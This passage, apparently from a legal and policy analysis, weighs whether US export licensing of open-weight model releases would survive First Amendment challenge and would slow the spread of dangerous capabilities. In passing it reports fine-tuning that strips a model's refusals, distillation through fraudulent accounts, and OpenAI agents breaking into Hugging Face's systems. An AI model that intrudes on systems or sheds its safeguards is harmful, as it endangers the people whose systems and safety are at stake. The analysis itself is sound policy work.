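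That policy is hard to combine with a licence requirement for American releases. If the Denver company waited months for BIS to answer, a customer in São Paulo or Chicago could download the comparable Chinese model in the meantime. A narrow rule for exceptionally dangerous models would conflict with the plan much less than one based on training operations, because the companies the plan is meant to help could still publish most of their models.

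## Would the First Amendment allow a narrower exclusion?

The First Amendment would probably let the government require a licence to publish the weights of a model that it has shown to be unusually dangerous, provided a court can quickly review any refusal. A licence requirement for every large model would be harder to defend, as would almost any scheme that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ran under its ordinary export procedures. These are predictions because, as *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out, the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech.

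A judge hearing a developer's challenge would first ask whether publishing weights is speech. If it is, the judge would look at what the rule targets, which determines how strong the government's reasons must be. Finally, the judge would examine the rule's procedures, because a rule that requires people to get permission before they speak must meet extra conditions.

### The cases on code

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. The State Department refused to let him share the source code or an academic paper about it, according to Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Bernstein sued, and the district court treated both the paper and the program as speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also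 ruled for him. It reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. It expressly left open the question of object code. By then the Commerce Department ran the encryption controls, and the panel found that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) gave officials too much discretion and applicants too few safeguards.

The panel's opinion has no legal force because the full Ninth Circuit withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case. The government settled before the court could rule again. Other judges still cite the panel's reasoning.

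Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export controls were lawful. *Junger* still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, though only on source code.

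The side seeking to restrict code won in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Film studios sued a magazine publisher for posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, agreed that the program was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the copyright law behind the order targeted what the program did.

*The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman, 2020) recounts more recent litigation over printed guns. The State Department ordered Cody Wilson to take down pistol files published by his group, Defense Distributed, and the group sued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the federal controls while the case continued, but it did not decide whether the files were speech. The two sides settled in 2018.

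New Jersey then made it a crime to give such files to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). Defense Distributed challenged that law too, and lost. In February, three Third Circuit judges ruled unanimously in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) that code can be protected speech but isn't automatically protected. The company had not offered enough facts to show that its files were expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). In April, the court refused to rehear the case, according to Knapp's *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (2026).

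Each side of the gun debate can find support in the ruling. *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), by the gun-control lawyers at Everytown Law, treats it as proof that states may regulate these files. That slightly overstates the ruling, since a company with better evidence of how people use its code to communicate might have won. Bloomberg Law concluded that the decision had improved technology companies' chances of getting some protection for their code.

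In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They argue that the appeals courts now disagree, and they want the justices to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The answer could affect model weights more than any earlier case. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a developer could not win just by saying that weights are a kind of code. It would have to describe what somebody expresses by publishing them, and to whom.

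### The case against weights as speech

Rozenshtein thinks the slogan "code is speech" misreads *Bernstein*, which established only that code can be speech. People write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are a very long list of numbers for a machine. Even a skilled engineer learns almost nothing from looking at them and has to run the model or analyse it with other software.

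He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr's criticism of *Junger*. Handing somebody a padlock to take apart may be the best way to explain how it works, but if that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech, since every object conveys information about itself. Publishing weights helps researchers learn about the model, but by Kerr's reasoning that isn't enough to make the weights speech.

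Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein developed the argument in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024), a defence of a California safety bill. They relied on the Supreme Court's usual description of communicative conduct, which requires a particular message that its audience would probably understand. They argued that no person composes the weights or can read them. They also argued that the developer doesn't intend the model to convey a particular message, because the point of a chatbot is that it can discuss things its makers know nothing about, such as the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm.

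A developer could answer that weights are scientific data, like seismograph readings, which scientists must be free to publish even though nobody can read them at a glance. Rozenshtein replies that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, and only rarely as a description of the world. He is right about most downloads. But a researcher who studies the weights themselves to find out how a model works would be a much better plaintiff than a company that wants to distribute its model as widely as possible.

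### The case for weights as speech

Civil-liberties groups and free-market organisations raised the constitutional objection in 2024, when the Commerce Department asked for comments on open models. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, said the government might have to tailor its policies to satisfy the First Amendment. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication or use of open models.

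The lawyer Michel Paradis makes the fullest version of the argument in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He separates a model's weights from the algorithms that use them. Algorithms are instructions, which courts protect only moderately. Weights are data, and a language model's weights represent an enormous collection of speech that people chose and arranged. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that compiling other people's speech is itself expressive, even when software does most of the compiling. Paradis therefore argues that a law targeting language models should face the same test as a law targeting anthologies.

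Paradis has a good reply to the point about unreadable numbers. Nobody can read the pits on a CD, but the First Amendment still protects the music. It also protects music without words, and even nonsense. He also rejects the claim that a model expresses nothing in particular. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts, and the difference would come from the developer's choices.

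The CD comparison is imperfect because a CD plays back what somebody recorded, while a model produces text that nobody wrote, in response to a prompt the developer never saw. Paradis concedes that a model transforms its source material far more than ordinary compression does. His point about the developer's choices is harder to answer. If Congress banned the release of models trained on socialist newspapers, it would be strange to uphold the law on the ground that weights are only numbers.

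Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A*, a paper from the policy group TechFreedom, that Americans have a right to receive information from a machine. He infers this from *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court held that the post office could not make an American return a card before receiving communist propaganda from China. Barthold is writing about a model's answers and not its weights, but he also argues that the state can't get around this right by cutting off the source. For this he relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court would not hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in the shop, because the seller would then stock fewer books and the public would have fewer to read.

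An export rule that banned posting weights would keep them from people in the United States as well as foreigners, so American readers would have a claim of their own. Rozenshtein accepts that users may have some right to use a model, but he argued in 2024 that most don't need the weights because they run closed models or use models in the cloud. That argument became weaker when the June 2026 order cut off every user of Fable 5.

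Judges have given few signs of how they would decide. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway of Florida said early in the case that she was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's words were speech, and the case later settled. She drew on a separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether any human makes an expressive choice when an AI system selects what to remove from a website. Barthold objects that Barrett was only raising questions. *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court? (Part One)* finds similar doubts in nearly all the justices' opinions in *Moody*.

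A developer would therefore probably lose if it argued only that its weights are its own speech. It would have a stronger case if it relied on the rights of people who want to use the model. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) compares AI systems to loudspeakers, which the First Amendment protects less strongly because they help people speak or listen but are not speech themselves. On that view, the government could restrict weights but would still have to give a court an adequate reason.

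### Content or function?

If the First Amendment gives publishing weights any protection, the test courts apply depends on why the government is restricting it. A law that restricts speech because of its subject or viewpoint faces *strict scrutiny*. The government must show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses. If the law is aimed at something else and affects speech only incidentally, courts apply *intermediate scrutiny*. The government must then show an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must not restrict much more speech than it needs to.

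The government would argue that it was restricting what weights do. It made the same argument about encryption, and the *Bernstein* panel rejected it because people write source code for other people as well as for computers, a reason that hardly applies to weights. Other courts have been more receptive to the argument. *Corley* accepted it for the DVD program, and the appeals court in Washington, where many suits against federal agencies end up, followed a similar approach in 2022 in another case about breaking copyright protection. Mark and Scher also cite a 2008 case in which a district court let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting nuclear simulation software, despite the defence that code is speech.

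Intermediate scrutiny can be lenient when national security is involved. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and still unanimously upheld a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it.

Officials often find out what a language model can do by reading what it writes, so if a model fails a safety test because it explains how to grow a dangerous virus, a judge might say that the government is restricting a text because of its subject. Mark and Scher think there is a real chance of this. They try to separate dangerous conduct from ideas by contrasting the virus test with DeepSeek's R1 model, which avoids discussing the Tiananmen Square protests. A rule that required models to avoid such topics would plainly be censorship. The virus example is less clear because instructions are also text.

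Even then the government might win. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution. The government didn't have to prove that the training would lead to an attack. Mark and Scher argue that publishing a dangerous model would also give violent groups resources they lack.

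The comparison is incomplete because the law in *Holder* covered help that people gave in coordination with a terrorist group, and the Court stressed that they remained free to speak independently on any subject. A developer that posts weights for everyone is not coordinating with anyone. *Holder* shows that the Court takes such dangers seriously and defers to the government's predictions about them, but the Court did not hold that the government may stop a publication addressed to the whole world.

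Officials can also violate the First Amendment by using a rule with a legitimate target to punish critics. In a dispute unrelated to export controls, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in retaliation for its public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a divided appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models in a related case. If BIS refused a licence to a developer that had criticised the president, the developer could claim retaliation whether or not weights are speech.

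### Is a licence to publish a prior restraint?

Courts distrust prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens, more than punishment afterwards. In the best-known case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government asked the courts to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that for a court to block it, publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". He wrote this in a separate opinion, but lawyers commonly treat the phrase as the standard.

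Very few orders blocking publication have met this standard. In 1979 a district court in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter with much of the same information, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

A flat ban on publishing weights would face something like that standard if weights are speech. A licence requirement is different, because the developer may get a yes. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court did not forbid film licensing altogether, but it required safeguards:

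- The censor must act within a short, fixed time, either by issuing the licence or by going to court.
- The government has the burden of starting the court case and of proving that it may stop the film.
- The court must decide promptly.

Other cases also require the law to give officials definite standards, so that they can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. The Justice Department called for much the same things in its 1978 advice on cryptography.

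In a 1971 case about obscene pictures that customs officers had seized, the Supreme Court defined "short" as 14 days for the government to start a court case and 60 days for the court to finish it.

If a judge found a weights rule content-neutral, the government might not need all of the *Freedman* safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court didn't require them for permits to hold events in a park. It still required standards clear enough to guide officials and let judges review their decisions, so Mark and Scher go too far in reading the case to mean that procedural safeguards become unnecessary.

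### What the export statute leaves out

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which gives BIS its authority, was not designed for licensing publication. It exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to consult the public before regulating and lets people challenge unreasonable decisions in court. Congress wanted export officials to be able to move fast and keep secrets. The exemption raises no constitutional problem when BIS licenses a shipment of machine tools, but it leaves large gaps in constitutional protection when someone needs a licence to publish.

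| Safeguard | What the cases on speech require | What an applicant to BIS gets |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Definite enough to guide officials and let a judge check their decision | Broad national-security and foreign-policy criteria, none of them written for open releases |
| Deadline | A short, fixed period | 90 days for BIS to decide or refer the case to the president, with no release in the meantime |
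| Burden | The government goes to court and proves its case | The developer has to obtain approval, and to sue if BIS refuses |
| Court review | A prompt decision by a judge | An appeal within BIS, but no review under the Administrative Procedure Act |

In 1999, the *Bernstein* panel criticised the EAR for much the same gaps. The government's best answer now would be that developers can still go to court. Judges don't read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly said so, and a company can also argue that BIS has exceeded its powers, as Legion LegalTech did over the June 2026 order. But Legion had to bring that case itself, and it never got a ruling. Under *Freedman*, the government would have had to go to court and explain its decision, whereas the letter to Anthropic gave no reasons.

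The administration's voluntary review of advanced models has a related weakness. As of October, officials had still not published its terms (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If Congress made the review compulsory without published terms, a developer could reasonably argue that the review had no standards at all.

### Building the safeguards into a licence

Vagle's advice to include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech is sensible. Without them, a court that finds weights are speech could strike down the whole system just when the government most wants to use it. Protections that turn out to be unnecessary would only reduce officials' speed and discretion somewhat over a small number of releases.

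Mark and Scher also advise lawmakers to assume a high level of First Amendment protection, although they think weights themselves probably have none. They favour *approval regulation*, in which a developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it, much as a drug company does for a new medicine. Their scheme could cover training and online access as well as open weights. They recommend clear approval tests tied to specific risks, and suggest that the government borrow from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety policies. If the tests matched what careful companies already do, a judge would more easily accept that the tests target real dangers.

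They also think Congress would have to pass a new law. Courts have become reluctant to let an agency use an old, general statute to regulate matters of great economic and political importance. BIS could therefore lose a case over a new paragraph in § 734.7 before a judge reached the First Amendment. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only "a narrow path" to regulating open-weight models.

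Suppose Congress took the time limits from the 1971 customs case and applied them to the Denver company that wants to post its weights on 1 March 2027. The licence might work like this:

1. The company gives the government its model and its own test results by 30 January.
2. Officials have 30 days to test for the dangers named in the law. If they do nothing, the company may publish on 1 March.
3. If they object, they have until 15 March to ask a federal court for an order, and they have to prove the danger.
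4. The judge decides by 14 May, hearing secret evidence in private where necessary.

The company could lose two and a half months, which is a long time in this industry. BIS could write the first two steps into its own regulations if it had authority over the release. It can't set deadlines for a federal judge, so Congress would have to enact the remaining steps.

### A licence for every large model

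The simplest rule would require a licence to post any weights that took more than 10^26 operations to train. This rule looks content-neutral because the threshold doesn't depend on what a model's output says, so it would probably face only intermediate scrutiny.

The weakest point of a narrower exclusion is that its threshold doesn't match the danger well. The rule would stop a large model with no dangerous abilities and miss a small one that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens. The joint Lawfare article emphasises that under intermediate scrutiny a law doesn't have to be the least restrictive possible, and judges do accept rough thresholds. They would more readily accept this one as a reason to test a model than to suppress it.

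The threshold also determines who must apply for a licence but sets no criteria for granting one. If BIS applied its normal country policies to open releases, the licence requirement would amount to a ban. If officials judged each application on its merits without written criteria, they would have the kind of discretion that the licensing cases forbid.

BIS could improve its position by leaving Americans another way to share the files, as the gun-file rule does. A weights rule could allow downloads by people who prove that they are in the United States and are not foreign persons. That would weaken American readers' First Amendment claim, though a student might still reasonably object to having to show a passport to download the weights.

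The developer, too, would have difficulty if it challenged the whole rule at once. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court sent two cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. A rule based on operations could also cover models of proteins or the weather, for which Paradis claims no more protection than scientific data already has.

### A licence for a demonstrated danger

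A narrower rule would require a licence only when tests have shown that a model has a dangerous ability named in the law. Congress might name breaking into widely used computer systems without human help, or substantially helping a non-expert make a listed pathogen. This rule would fit the danger much better, because the government would have evidence about the particular model and harmless models could be published freely.

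This rule is weakest when the ability it names is giving people information. A hacking test measures whether the model gets into a system, so the government can plausibly say its concern is what the weights do. A pathogen test may measure how well the model explains something, which makes the rule look like a ban on a subject. Courts have allowed the government to punish people for distributing instructions for making drugs or evading tax, as Paradis notes, but punishment after publication is easier to justify than a licence before it. The rule would have a fair chance of surviving strict scrutiny if it covered a pathogen that could kill very large numbers of people, but probably not if it covered a vaguer danger, such as harm to foreign policy.

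How the law defines covered systems also matters. The ENFORCE Act's definition extended to systems that merely resembled a dangerous one, so a developer could not easily have told in advance whether its model met the definition, and an official could have interpreted it to cover almost any system. A better law would specify how much fine-tuning testers may do and what result counts as failure.

Anyone can already download a comparable Chinese model. If it can break into the same systems, the government would struggle to show that stopping the Denver release prevents any harm, and a judge might ask why the company shouldn't publish its model when a competitor already has. An exemption for models no more dangerous than the best public one would largely remove this objection.

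A rule that combined a training threshold with a requirement to demonstrate danger would be easier to defend than either alone. The threshold would determine which developers have to submit a model for testing, and the government could go to court to stop a model's release only if the model was shown to be dangerous. A small specialised model could still escape testing, so the law would need another trigger for models trained on, say, pathogen data.

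### Papers and source code

None of the main arguments against protecting weights applies to a research paper. Rozenshtein expressly excludes academic research and readable source code from his argument, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect both, though perhaps commercial work somewhat less. People write papers to explain ideas to each other, and a paper on a new training method is ordinary scientific speech even if a foreign laboratory uses it to build a better model.

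Mark and Scher consider a system for classifying dangerous AI research, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it. They conclude that enforcing it would be a prior restraint like the one the government sought in the Pentagon Papers case. The government would need hard evidence that a particular paper would cause immediate and irreparable damage, and they doubt it could produce that for AI risks that are still speculative. In the *Progressive* case, it could at least point to the effects of hydrogen bomb tests.

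This matters for a weights rule because developers usually release several things together. The Denver company might post its weights along with training code, test results and a paper explaining how the model works. If an order blocked the entire release, the company could win the right to publish the paper and the code even if it had no right to publish the weights. Congress or BIS would be wise to limit the rule to the weights file and keep the present exclusions for everything else. Some cases would still be hard to classify, such as a paper that prints a few thousand of a model's weights to show which ones detect a lie. A judge would probably treat those numbers as part of the paper, since nobody could run the model with those numbers alone.

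## Would a narrower exclusion keep weights from spreading?

Even a licence requirement that survived in court would probably do little to keep model weights from spreading in late 2026. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers publish them without US approval. The rule would matter more if an American company wanted to publish a model as good as the best closed ones. Stopping that release might delay public access to equal capability by roughly three to ten months, depending on the capability and how one measures the gap between open and closed models.

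### Who publishes the strongest open models?

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 368 for the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier version of Fable had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days before. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models, which put it about three months behind K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese open model.

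Other methods give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model was significantly better. When it required the open model to score higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Even these figures may make open models look better than they are, because their developers seem to tune them harder for public benchmarks and closed developers don't release everything they have. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. US government testers put another Chinese open model about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI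 evaluation*.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months on cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

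A model can be close to the leaders overall and still be weak at a particular dangerous skill. Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind the leaders when its weights came out. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

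Chinese developers also lead in use. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese open language models 1.15 billion times and American ones 723 million times, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Developers built about 70 per cent of new fine-tuned versions from Chinese models. In August, eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

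Download counts are a rough measure because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and serve thousands of employees. Lambert and Brand also found that about three-quarters of downloads were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which are far from the most capable. The figures are better evidence of whose models people build on than of how far dangerous abilities have spread.

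Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep publishing weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that most Chinese laboratories release their weights and sell their best products for much less than competitors charge. Wide use then helps them improve the models, which attracts more users. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that other people had made more than 300,000 models from its Qwen family.

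### What the export statute says about foreign supply

In the statement of policy of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), reproduced by CustomsMobile, Congress declared that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective.

The section on emerging technology, which Commerce cited against Anthropic in June 2026, is more specific. Under the text on FindLaw, the agencies that identify such a technology must take into account:

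- its development in foreign countries;
- the effect that controls may have on its development in the United States;
- how effective the controls would be at limiting its spread abroad.

Officials have to weigh these points, but the section does not forbid them from controlling something that foreigners already have. All three points count against requiring a licence for a model no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the argument from foreign supply is much weaker for a model well ahead of every open one.

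The State Department must also propose that international export control groups add the technology to their lists. If a group has not done so after three years, the agency in charge may decide whether national security justifies keeping the American control. Three years is many times longer than the time by which open models now lag behind closed ones. China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, so even a quick agreement there would not bind Moonshot.

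### Could US law reach a Chinese laboratory's release?

If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its 2025 rule on foreign-trained weights to open models, its authority over a Chinese release would depend on which chips the laboratory had used. The extended rule might have covered Kimi K3, if the White House was right that its developer, Moonshot, had used export-controlled Nvidia servers. But BIS would have to prove which chips a laboratory had used, and Chinese companies are moving to domestic ones, according to Truth on the Market.

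Enforcement would be even harder. Moonshot can post a file from Beijing whether or not BIS has granted a licence. The United States could punish the company afterwards by cutting off its chips or its American business. That threat might deter a laboratory that depends on either, but the punishment would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

### Acting before release

AISI points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can never ban users or withdraw the model. A licence requirement therefore has to apply before release, and officials need to know by then what the model can do.

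They may have some time to find out, because developers often sell access to a model before publishing it. Moonshot put K3 online eleven days before it released the weights, and UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment four days before the release. In November, the American company Thinking Machines began selling access to a model whose weights it planned to release later, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

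The test was quick and therefore incomplete. The testers estimated K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which other tests they could run.

Researchers also keep discovering what a model can do after its release. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which was already public, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The developer of a closed model could have blocked such requests, but GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, has no control over other people's copies. A licensing rule would sometimes miss dangers discovered only after release, though it could still catch those that were obvious beforehand.

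### Why a compute threshold misses dangerous models

A threshold of 10^26 training operations would not have covered the leading open models of early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold. Its estimates for the leading DeepSeek and Z.ai models of December 2025 are even lower.

Training methods are improving so quickly that any fixed compute threshold is misleading. K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch's index than Grok 4, a closed model that xAI had released about six months earlier and trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations. That estimate is speculative, but K2.5 took fewer operations to train unless the estimate is more than 80 times too high. BIS could lower the threshold to cover K2.5, but that would also cover the original GPT-4 of 2023, which was far less capable and took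 more than three times as many operations to train.

Distillation weakens the threshold further. According to Truth on the Market, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Suppose that one laboratory trained on all of them, that each contained 2,000 tokens, and that its model used 50 billion parameters on each token. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, the calculation is:

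6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 10^22 operations

That is less than 0.2 per cent of the total for K2.5. The AI Diffusion Rule would have started to count the other model's training at a share of ten per cent. On these assumptions, the laboratory could have trained on every exchange dozens of times without reaching that share.

But distillation may not transfer every ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at writing exploits than the leading American models.

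Fine-tuning happens mostly after release and can take very little computing power. It can remove a model's refusals or teach it a specialised skill, so the number of operations in the original training run indicates little about what users will do with the result. MacCarthy cites a researcher who asked an open Chinese model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though this doesn't show that its instructions would have worked.

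Compression lets people run capable models on less hardware. A developer can store each weight less precisely, or train a small model to imitate a large one. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If BIS counted only the operations used to train the small model, the developer could easily stay below the threshold. Counting the large model's operations too would be sensible, but BIS would have to rely on the developer's records, because a weights file doesn't show how much training went into it.

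Judging by Epoch's figures, many dangerous models may not be among the largest. A threshold is usually defended on the grounds that it need only identify models for officials to test, but it would miss any dangerous models that fall below it.

### What would a capability test need?

Officials could instead license models according to what they can do. To test a model, officials would need to turn off its safeguards, try some fine-tuning, and use questions that developers hadn't seen, because open models do much worse on private benchmarks.

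A test can also miss an ability if it allows too few attempts. UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, and it completed the whole attack once. A low success rate could be enough for a criminal who can keep trying. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, a test with three attempts would miss the ability 73 per cent of the time, and a test with ten would miss it 35 per cent of the time.

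The law would then need to set a threshold score. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that succeeded there in one of ten attempts might succeed often against a badly protected small business and almost never against a bank. Officials would have to decide which of these outcomes justified stopping a release.

### What would researchers and businesses lose?

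The rule's downside depends on how many releases it stopped. Models already online would stay there, and a rule for American developers would not affect new Chinese models. A requirement that covered one exceptional model every year or two would have a much smaller downside than one covering every large release.

Researchers need weights for some work they can't do through a website, such as studying how a model reaches its answers. AISI uses open weights in its safety research, though it has documented their dangers more thoroughly than most. A downloaded model also stays the same, so a scientist can repeat an experiment after the developer has moved to a newer model.

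For start-ups, the main attraction is often price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research company SlashData, 79 per cent of respondents used open models, including 29 per cent who used nothing else. Mozilla campaigns for open source, but it also reports that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that larger companies are taking an interest as well.

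Security teams can run an open model on their own machines and study an attack without sending out private data. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Delangue is right about defenders with expert staff, such as Hugging Face, and Papadatos is right about most hospitals, which lack such staff. GLM-5.2 is Chinese, so an American licence requirement would not have stopped Hugging Face from using it.

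American open models would be the main loss. Just Security argues that shutting down their development probably wouldn't slow China, and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. That is plausible, because Chinese models took the lead in downloads without any American restriction. American models also have users to lose. Lambert and Brand found that two of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had exceptionally strong adoption for their size. But Just Security's argument is about a complete shutdown, whereas a company that lost permission to release one model could still publish its others.

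The industry letter against broad restrictions, which Nvidia and Microsoft signed in the summer of 2026, has the same limitation. It is reasonable evidence that many businesses would suffer from a ban, but has much less bearing on a licence for a model that tests have shown to be dangerous. MacCarthy agrees with the signatories that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks their campaign "overshot its mark" by helping to get open models exempted from safety review altogether. An essay in Lawfare criticises both camps for arguing in absolutes. Some signatories also had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents out computers to run them.

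### The case for trying

Few American companies can train a leading model, and Anthropic and OpenAI both complied when the government intervened in 2026. BIS would not need to watch the whole internet to stop such companies from publishing.

Far more people adapt models than release original ones. Individual users and groups with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads on the site, according to Hugging Face (2026). A rule covering every modified version would require everyone who adapts a model to comply, so controlling only the original release makes more sense.

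The government might also restrict a dangerous model after its release, because American law can reach hosting sites and cloud companies. MacCarthy wants them to enforce a ban, which he compares to gun laws that improve public safety even though some people break them. The dangerous model would move to black markets on the internet, which ordinary companies don't use.

A narrower exclusion would probably reduce casual use. It would do less to stop a determined group, because other hosting sites exist, such as China's ModelScope. At one byte per parameter, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters is 1.1 terabytes, which takes about a day to download on a 100-megabit-per-second home connection. Running it well takes expensive hardware, which American cloud companies could refuse to provide, but foreign ones might not. A takedown order would also face legal trouble if it relied on sanctions powers.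 Truth on the Market notes that courts used the exemption for informational materials to block parts of the restrictions on TikTok in 2020.

MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach offshore companies, so he proposes cooperating with China on specific dangers such as biological weapons. He thinks the United States would have more leverage if it required every model to pass safety tests before entering the American market. That requirement might influence a Chinese company that sells access to Americans, but it would matter less to one that only gave its weights away.

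### How much delay would a US-only rule buy?

Delay has some value even if the weights eventually spread. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. Truth on the Market, which opposes these controls, concedes that they may give the United States time and says their value depends on how it uses that time. It also cites a study of American export restrictions on China from 2007, which reduced imports of the targeted goods at first but led the affected Chinese companies to spend more on research. Those restrictions covered physical goods, so the comparison with weights is loose.

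A US-only rule delays public access to a model of a given quality from the day the American company would have published it until somebody abroad publishes an equally good one. If the American model is two months behind the leading closed models and the best foreign open models are six months behind, the delay is four months. If the American model is no better than a foreign one that people can already download, there is no delay.

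The estimates below assume that foreign developers keep publishing models and stay as far behind the leaders as they are now, that the American rule doesn't change their pace, and that nobody leaks the blocked model. They also assume that a model's test scores are a fair guide to how dangerous it is.

| How far the best open models trail closed ones | Delay if the American model equals the best closed one | Delay if it is two months behind | Delay if it is six months behind |
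|---|---|---|---|
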